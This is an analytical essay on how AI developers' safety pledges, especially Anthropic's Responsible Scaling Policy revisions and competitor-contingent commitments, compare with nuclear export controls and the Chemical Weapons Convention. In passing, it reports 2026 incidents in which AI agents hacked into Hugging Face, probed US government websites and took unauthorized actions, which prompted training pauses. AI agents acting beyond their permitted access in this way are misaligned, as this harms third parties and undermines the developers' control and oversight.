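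Amodei admits that leading the field gives a company the most influence on the others but also accelerates the whole field. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some because they believe it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds more capable AI.

### The pause pledge and its escape clause

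Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company cannot keep up with its own safety procedures. This was largely a unilateral commitment, a promise of restraint that a firm makes regardless of what its rivals do.

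Anthropic's pause pledge had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer, malicious or not, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation.

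Anthropic did little to publicize the wider exception. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The pledge did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these filters, and found it could run them at reasonable cost. In the same month it narrowed the accompanying security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question did not warrant it.

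Higher levels threatened to be far more burdensome. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automated AI research, which Williams and Freund describe as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic added that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

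### Version 3.0 and the collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

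The three-team race supports this argument if several careless rivals are close together, but the two-team race counts against it if there is only one close rival. The AI frontier looks more like the first case. Anthropic's reasoning also depends on the value of what it would do with its position, such as safety research and policy work, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that value.

Competition was one of several reasons. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, while slower, more realistic studies gave ambiguous results. Governments were prioritising economic growth and competitiveness. The research organisation RAND had judged that its highest standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible"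 and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and issue a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Much of the rest, including protection against theft by well-resourced attackers, is now only a recommendation. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

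Four revisions followed by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a risk report, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated research and reduced access to unredacted risk reports, which all staff with ordinary clearance could previously read. Anthropic now has to share them with at least 200 employees. The reduced access may make leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice a problem.

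### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy also contains competitor-contingent commitments, promises of restraint that apply only if rivals show similar restraint or lag well behind. In version 3.4 there are three:

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while it still has a significant lead |
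| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

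A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that indicates that automated research is doubling the pace of AI progress. The two promises to delay apply only once a model meets this definition.

The promise for a company in the lead resembles the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead allows more safety. The promise to match careful competitors fits a stag hunt, in which a company is careful if it expects the others to be. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is when pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic would then have to rely on its unilateral commitments and its own judgement. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but does not promise one.

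Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information about its competitors. Under the old policy, the strict rule stayed in place when Anthropic was uncertain about rivals, but under the new one that uncertainty leaves it with no duty to delay. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if others were careless to weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

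### The charge of broken promises

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but became more favourable after a closer look. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They value the risk reports, especially because these also cover models that Anthropic uses internally. Their main worry is that the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have warned the public in a way that a risk report cannot, and other companies may weaken their policies without becoming more transparent. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

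The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this makes it harder to build trust among laboratories and between laboratories and governments. The theory of cooperation gives his complaint some support, because restraint in a stag hunt depends on each company believing that the others will keep their word. A company that withdraws a prominent promise gives its rivals a reason to doubt its word.

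Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. According to thezvi, Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake, and he was not at Anthropic when the company made them.

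His defence fits the policy after October 2024 better than the original. The 2023 exception covered a reckless actor and an imminent catastrophe, a much more extreme case than a rival with weaker safeguards. People who relied on the first version had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise. Readers of the later versions had less reason to think so, although the company still encouraged the stricter reading in its own summaries.

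### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protections. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

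OpenAI's rule is closer to Anthropic's 2024 exception than to version 3.0, because strict safeguards remain the default and OpenAI has to justify departing from them. If every leading company followed such a rule, none would be the first to cut its precautions. But a single company that didn't follow it could lower the standard for everyone, because the minimum depends on the least careful rival. Anthropic's promise to keep its existing ASL-3 protections instead sets a fixed but modest minimum.

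OpenAI promised more in 2018, when, as Askell and colleagues recount, it pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Its more recent commitments have also begun to change. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

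### Whether a lone pause fails

Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge and gave competition as a reason, which is evidence that a voluntary promise is fragile when keeping it would soon hurt the company. Anthropic gained from loosening the control and also had the power to do so. Outsiders could see the change, because Anthropic publishes each version of the policy with a list of revisions, but they could punish it only by trusting the company less.

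The episode is much weaker evidence that a lone pause would fail, because Anthropic never tried one under the pledge. In version 3.4, it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic may still be right that a lone pause would fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company expects a pause by one developer would mostly give the lead to whoever keeps going.

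OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company then postponed its largest planned training run and kept much of the work on its next major model, Astra, suspended. Astra seemed likely to cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards before development could resume. The commitment OpenAI had made in advance appears to have constrained it to some extent.

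Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training too (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). OpenAI paused again in September after finding that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites, and it expected to have to do so again (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*).

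These delays suggest that a company in a close race can sometimes stop. However, the ones with a known length lasted weeks, most followed embarrassing incidents, and the summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came close together. None tested a long pause by one company while its rivals carried on.

The commercial cost is also uncertain. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to protect the model against theft. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the next generation, possibly the same delay or an extension of it. The same post proposed legislation to slow the whole field. Nolan reports that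 Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what a year's pause would cost, but investors evidently do not punish every delay.

Employees had meanwhile asked for something more reliable than separate decisions by each company. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Anthropic's Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

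The letter may have made restraint easier by showing each company that senior people at its rivals would accept a common slowdown. Some people in the industry thought it led directly to the summer pauses, although the incidents alone are enough to explain them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic also called for a verifiable mechanism, which the letter could not provide because its signatories could not inspect a rival laboratory or penalize a company that secretly kept training.

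## Nuclear exports: inspections, supplier agreements and the Khan network

In the 1970s, governments that exported nuclear technology had much the same problem as today's AI developers. Most preferred strict conditions on sales, but none wanted to lose orders to a rival with looser ones. Unlike AI developers, they already had a treaty and an international inspectorate. Over the next thirty years, they tightened controls after each major failure.

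### How the controls fit together

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants produce the uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. These plants are a choke point, because a country that has only ordinary power reactors cannot easily make a bomb. Reprocessing is dual-use like enrichment, since power stations can reuse the plutonium as fuel. Four controls apply to both:

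| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 | Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections; in return they get access to civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, called safeguards | Inspectors measure nuclear material and compare it with what the country has declared | Sites that the country has not declared |
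| National export licences | A government can refuse a sale and prosecute an exporter | Goods missing from its list, and exporters in countries with weak laws |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), founded in 1975 | Supplier governments, now 48, agree on conditions of sale and lists of controlled goods | Suppliers outside the group, and members that ignore its voluntary rules |

Article III.2 of the treaty allows members to export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process it, only under safeguards. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak, 1993) explains that the treaty does not define that equipment. A committee of exporters under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, therefore drew up a "trigger list" in 1974, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

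Licensing officers examine the seller and inspectors examine the buyer, so either may catch what the other misses. An inspector may find a plant even if a front company deceived the licensing officer, and purchase records may reveal a plant that a country has hidden from inspectors. But the same governments issue the licences, run the NSG and sit on the IAEA's board. The IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, where five of these governments hold vetoes, so punishment depends on what the powerful states want at the time.

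### Reactor sales in the 1970s

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil between two and eight large reactors, worth $2 billion to $8 billion. According to *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* (Gall, 1976), the deal promised contracts for some 300 German firms and secured 13,000 jobs at the manufacturer, Kraftwerk Union. It also included an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, although Brazil had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its military government wanted to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions. France had also agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant.

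In *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Lord)*, Winston Lord, who headed the US State Department's policy planning staff, told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that West Germany had won reactor orders in Brazil by offering sensitive technology as a sweetener. Westinghouse and General Electric had lost sales there because the United States would not supply that technology. Lord feared that conservatives in Congress would press the United States to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology aggressively too, which would have been a race to the bottom.

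Gall adds another reason for the American loss. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts for enriched fuel because its plants had no spare capacity. A Westinghouse spokesman said that until then the company had thought the Brazilian business was nearly "locked up". The two explanations fit together, since a country that could no longer count on American fuel had more reason to want an enrichment plant.

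Political scientist Eliza Gheorghe builds a general theory on this kind of competition in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). Buyers can make suppliers compete with one another, and even a supplier negotiating alone feels pressure because it knows the buyer could go elsewhere. By her formula, a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose four to compete against each other in 210 ways.

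A simple example shows what a shared rule can change. Suppose two vendors compete for a contract that would bring a profit of 100, and a vendor that alone offers an enrichment plant is sure to win. The expected profits are:

| | Rival refuses to offer the plant | Rival offers the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor refuses | 50 | 0 |
| Vendor offers the plant | 100 | 50 |

A vendor loses 50 by refusing, whatever its rival does. But if both refuse, each expects 50, the same as when both make the offer. A rule that binds both vendors removes the penalty for refusing, because the buyer can't take the order elsewhere, and the vendors lose nothing as a group. Each could still gain 50 by cheating, so the others have to be able to detect it. Cheating is fairly easy to detect when the sale is an enrichment plant, which takes years to build, but much harder when it is a crate of electrical parts.

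### India's test and the suppliers' bargain

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian reactor, which used American heavy water. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed and had attached no IAEA safeguards to it (Stewart 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). Two months before the test, an American government committee had warned that the main obstacle to tighter rules was that suppliers might ignore the trigger list if they expected France, which had not joined the treaty, to sell the same goods without safeguards.

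The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes this warning. It also shows that West Germany would attend a suppliers' meeting only if all the key suppliers accepted, and that American officials did not expect Japan to join without France. These commitments depended on what competitors did, much like the ones Anthropic adopted in 2026. They could support an agreement if France took part, but they gave everyone a reason to stay away if it did not.

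Kissinger persuaded France to join by promising that the group would decide by consensus, meet confidentially and leave existing contracts alone. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, first met in London in April 1975 and settled their guidelines by the end of the year. A buyer of anything on the trigger list had to accept IAEA safeguards, protect the material physically and promise not to use it for explosives. Suppliers also agreed to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Commercial rivalry had made the agreement necessary, but it also gave France a reason to accept common rules. According to Stewart, French officials were willing to harmonise the rules to avoid "distortions between the supplier countries caused by a desire to gain commercial advantage".

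The suppliers accepted weaker rules to reach consensus. Canada wanted them to demand full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities and not just the imported ones, but France refused. The promise to leave existing contracts alone also protected the sales to Brazil and Pakistan. American diplomats had to address those sales separately, and by 1977 France had agreed to cancel the Pakistani plant. The Brazilian deal went ahead on a smaller scale, and half a century later Brazil has completed only one of the German reactors.

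International transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology fell steeply after 1975, according to Early's (2020) review of Gheorghe's article. The timing is consistent with the suppliers' common rule having contributed, but US pressure on individual suppliers probably explains much of the decline.

### Pakistan's purchases and the idle years

The guidelines covered nuclear plants and specialised equipment but not ordinary industrial goods that could also be used in a weapons programme. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist in the Netherlands, had access to the centrifuge designs of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He passed the designs to Pakistan in 1974, returned there in 1975 to run its enrichment programme, and bought many of the parts from Urenco's suppliers.

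Britain learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, devices that control the frequency of an electric current. Lifts and many other machines use them, but certain high-frequency models suit centrifuges. Stewart quotes a British official who worried that treating all such goods as sensitive "would seriously penalize British exports". In October 1978 an official in the Department of Trade accepted export controls on inverters despite misgivings about the effect on other trade, but Pakistan had working centrifuges that same year.

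Britain then had to approach other governments one by one, first five whose firms were thought to make inverters, then six whose firms might. It did not use the NSG, which held a full meeting in September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. British officials were also wary of asking the Soviet Union for help, because they mainly wanted to keep Pakistan from moving closer to Moscow.

Strulak, who chaired the NSG's 1992 meeting, blames commercial interest for the long gap between meetings. Some suppliers did not want to go beyond the 1977 conditions, and attempts to discuss full-scope safeguards in the mid-1980s failed. Stewart, working from British archives, puts more weight on France's refusal to accept obligations like the treaty's and on the Carter administration's decision to pursue its campaign against reprocessing outside the NSG. His evidence is stronger for the late 1970s,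 when the meetings stopped, but Strulak's explanation is more plausible for the following decade. Canada had required full-scope safeguards since 1976, while Japan did not require them until 1989 and West Germany until 1990, so Canada competed for years against less demanding suppliers.

Commercial pressure had slowed the controls on parts, and Cold War strategy then removed much of the penalty for buying them. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States waived its nuclear sanctions on Pakistan because it needed the country as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance.

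### Iraq and the repairs of the 1990s

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, parts of it close to buildings the IAEA had checked for years. Many NSG members had sold Iraq equipment that ended up in the programme, some of it not specifically nuclear. Inspections and export licensing had both failed because inspectors checked only what Iraq declared and licensing officers checked only for items on their lists.

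The suppliers quickly tightened their own rules. In Warsaw in April 1992, 27 countries adopted controls on about 65 kinds of dual-use equipment, material and technology. A member must refuse a sale if there is an unacceptable risk that the buyer will divert the goods to a weapons programme or to facilities without safeguards. The group also made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. France dropped its old objection and joined the treaty that year.

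NSG members began to notify one another when they refused a licence, and agreed not to approve essentially the same dual-use sale without first consulting the government that had refused it. A British firm that turns down even a small order from a doubtful customer therefore has less reason to fear that a German firm will fill it, and the German government learns of the doubts. Strulak says the NSG's work was partly intended to help nuclear trade by ensuring that no supplier had an unfair advantage.

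In 1997 the IAEA strengthened its inspections with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it must provide information about their entire nuclear industry, including research, manufacturing and exports. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but countries that want to hide something can refuse.

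### Khan's network and Resolution 1540

Khan had learned to evade export controls when buying equipment, and from the late 1980s he used the same contacts to sell. His network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Middlemen in Dubai, Europe and South Africa divided the work among workshops in several countries, so that few suppliers saw the whole order. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts and later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

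In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts from Malaysia bound for Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programme, and its disclosures exposed much of the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Khan spent about five years under house arrest. Several of his associates in Europe and South Africa received short or suspended sentences.

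Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, were outside the NSG and had weak export laws. Anyone who wanted to evade the group's controls could place orders there, just as buyers in the 1970s had turned to the supplier with the fewest conditions. The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to adopt controls on strategic trade, as Early notes. The resolution is aimed mainly at terrorists and other non-state groups, but Early thinks it has also made dual-use goods harder for governments to obtain. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), many countries outside the NSG now follow its guidelines partly to meet this obligation.

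Resolution 1540 works slowly and has no automatic penalty for governments that neglect it. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010. Still, the network's record is consistent with controls having had some effect. Gheorghe considers the black market a much less effective route to the bomb than legal trade, and Libya, which paid Khan's network for years, never built a working enrichment plant.

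### The waiver for India

In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its nuclear test had prompted the suppliers to form the group. The United States proposed the exemption because it wanted India as a partner in Asia, where China was growing stronger, and American companies hoped for large reactor contracts. France and Russia wanted to sell reactors too. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the governments that resisted. Any of them could have blocked the exemption, because the group works by consensus, but they gave way after intense American lobbying.

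In return, India separated its civilian plants from its military ones, placed 14 of its 22 reactors under IAEA safeguards and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. Supporters of the waiver could argue that India was never going to disarm, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting few or none. However, India kept eight reactors outside safeguards, and importing fuel for the civilian ones left more of its own scarce uranium for weapons. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology saw India obtain that technology without giving up its weapons.

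According to the National Security Archive's account, the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime". One reason is that other suppliers could cite it. In 2010 China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards either, and defended the sale as part of an agreement made before China joined the NSG. The American companies gained little. By 2025 none of them had started building a reactor in India, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

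The waiver was a different kind of failure from Khan's smuggling. The governments that enforced the rule openly changed it, so no supplier had to cheat. Better inspections or longer lists of controlled goods would not have prevented it.

### Iran and the treaty in 2026

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before June 2025 the IAEA inspected its facilities almost daily. Inspectors knew that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that bomb makers prefer. By the IAEA's usual measure, about 42 kg of such uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stockpile could supply about ten. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran shut the inspectors out of them.

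A second war began in February 2026. In a November report, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared nuclear material. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear plant in September but had no access to other facilities. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

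Iran says the United States and Israel have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the needs of its power plants, and the strikes do not excuse that. But they show how one layer of containment can damage another. Inspections depend on access that the inspected government can withdraw, and the attempt to punish Iran by force left outsiders knowing less about its uranium. Export controls can do little to compensate, since Iran now builds its own centrifuges.

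The treaty's members met in New York in April and May 2026 for their five-yearly review and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says they deadlocked over Iran, whereas Jiji Press (2026), in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, cites differences over disarmament. Geo News (2026), in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, reports that negotiators had already removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and all mention of North Korea's programme from the draft. The failure left the treaty's obligations and the suppliers' lists unchanged, but it may make governments less willing to enforce them, especially as the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February.

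### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it. Gheorghe's count by period shows how much the spread slowed:

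| Period | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | 7 | One every 4 years or so |
| 1975–1990 | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | 1 | One in 24 years |

The numbers are small, but the decline began around the time suppliers agreed on common rules. Gheorghe attributes the decline to the great powers, which can restrain competition among suppliers when one power dominates or when rivalry between them eases. Early thinks the growth of the treaty, the suppliers' groups and related agreements is a simpler explanation. He also suggests that suppliers learned from India's test which technologies were too dangerous to share. These explanations overlap a good deal, since the NSG needed American and Soviet cooperation.

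Statistical work on civilian nuclear assistance gives some support to export controls. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors, makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. But a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, which may explain part of the link.

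Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) takes the opposing view. Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country more technically able to build a bomb, but argues that it also brings more scrutiny and makes sanctions more painful, because the country may depend on foreign fuel and equipment. If he is right, controlled trade can restrain a buyer better than no trade. The disagreement may partly be about conditions of sale, since India received its help before there was a common rule and later buyers faced much stricter terms.

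Governments also made dangerous exports for strategic reasons. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studies transfers of the most sensitive nuclear technology and emphasises the supplier's strategic position. France helped Israel in the 1950s, when both regarded Egypt as an enemy, and China helped Pakistan to counter India. Shared rules for commercial exports have little effect on a government that wants its customer to have nuclear weapons.

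Most countries never tried to build nuclear weapons. According to the publisher's summary of Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom*, more than thirty did, so at least two-thirds of those stopped or failed. Alliances are part of the reason. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, while South Korea and Taiwan abandoned secret work in the 1970s and 1980s after the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, partly because of the cost.

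Export controls probably did more to delay weapons programmes and make them visible than to stop them. The delay and visibility were valuable where an ally could apply pressure, as in South Korea, and much less so in Pakistan, where the United States knew about the programme but had other priorities. George Vest, the American official who negotiated the 1975 guidelines, told Kissinger at the time that the guidelines could not prevent a country from developing the technology on its own.

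Gheorghe expects the spread of nuclear weapons to speed up again as power becomes more evenly divided and the United States, China and Russia find it harder to restrain suppliers together. Early replies that the next 10 to 20 years will test her theory against his. If the treaty and the suppliers' rules are strong enough by themselves, sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology should stay rare even when the great powers disagree.

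## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol: treaties that penalise staying outside

The Khan network placed orders in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where weak export laws let local firms take business that firms elsewhere had to refuse. The negotiators of two treaties tried to remove this advantage by restricting trade with countries that did not join. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer. Those gases are not a dual-use technology, but the protocol used the same method. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) gives two reasons for such rules: they encourage countries to join, and they stop outsiders from profiting from other countries'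 restraint.

### Which chemicals the treaty watches

Nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, turns into mustard agent in a single step, as the US Office of Technology Assessment (1993) pointed out in a report to Congress. Ordinary commercial equipment is enough to make many weapons, so there is no choke point comparable to uranium enrichment. The treaty therefore bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including ones nobody has invented yet. For monitoring, it sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and a residual category:

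| Category | Yearly output a plant must declare | Output that opens it to routine inspection | Notice of inspection | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons such as sarin and their final ingredients, with almost no commercial use | 100 g | 100 g | 24 hours | Banned |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | Banned since April 2000 |
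| Schedule 3: chemicals with large civilian markets, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | Need a certificate of peaceful use |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | No restriction |

According to the Federal Register (1999), the trade ban on Schedule 2 chemicals also bars members from importing them from non-members. The American version of the ban was still in force in February 2026, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals* shows.

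### Inspectors in private plants

A company declares its production to its own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors then visit some plants to check the declarations and make sure nobody is producing Schedule 1 chemicals there.

Companies feared that the inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The treaty limits most visits to 24 hours, or 96 hours for Schedule 2 plants, and companies may cover sensitive equipment. A government can also negotiate a facility agreement, which sets out in advance what inspectors may see at a particular plant. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might add only slightly to industrial espionage, since spies had many easier methods.

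The inspectors have made more than 3,000 visits to industrial sites, according to Diplomat Magazine. They planned 241 a year before the pandemic and 200 in each of 2024 and 2025, and expected to return to 241 in 2026. Plants in the residual category accounted for 130 of the 200. Roughly 4,000 such plants worldwide are open to inspection, so the average plant has about a 3% chance (130 / 4,000) of a visit in a given year. That may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but inspectors would probably miss a plant that made an illegal batch over a few weeks.

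Challenge inspections were supposed to fill this gap. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The host learns the exact location only 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. It must let them in, but it can negotiate which rooms and records they see.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that accused another would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and it might face a request in return. It might also have to reveal how it learned about the site.

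### Why American chemical companies supported a ban

The US chemical industry once opposed chemical disarmament. Part of it made chemical weapons during the First World War, and it lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in the Vietnam War later persuaded companies that military work could damage their image.

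By 1978, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association began to support a treaty, the industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no weapons sales to lose. Restraint therefore cost chemical companies much less than it cost the reactor vendors of the 1970s, whose customers wanted the dangerous technology itself. The association also preferred to help write the rules rather than leave them to diplomats.

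In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators for more inspections. The existing plan concentrated on makers of dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The companies proposed random inspections of every plant worldwide that could make a weapon or its ingredients, which would deter cheats and spread the burden to foreign competitors. The US government liked the idea at first but later helped to narrow it, because it would have opened sensitive military sites to routine inspection. The final treaty covers more plants than the original plan but fewer than industry had proposed.

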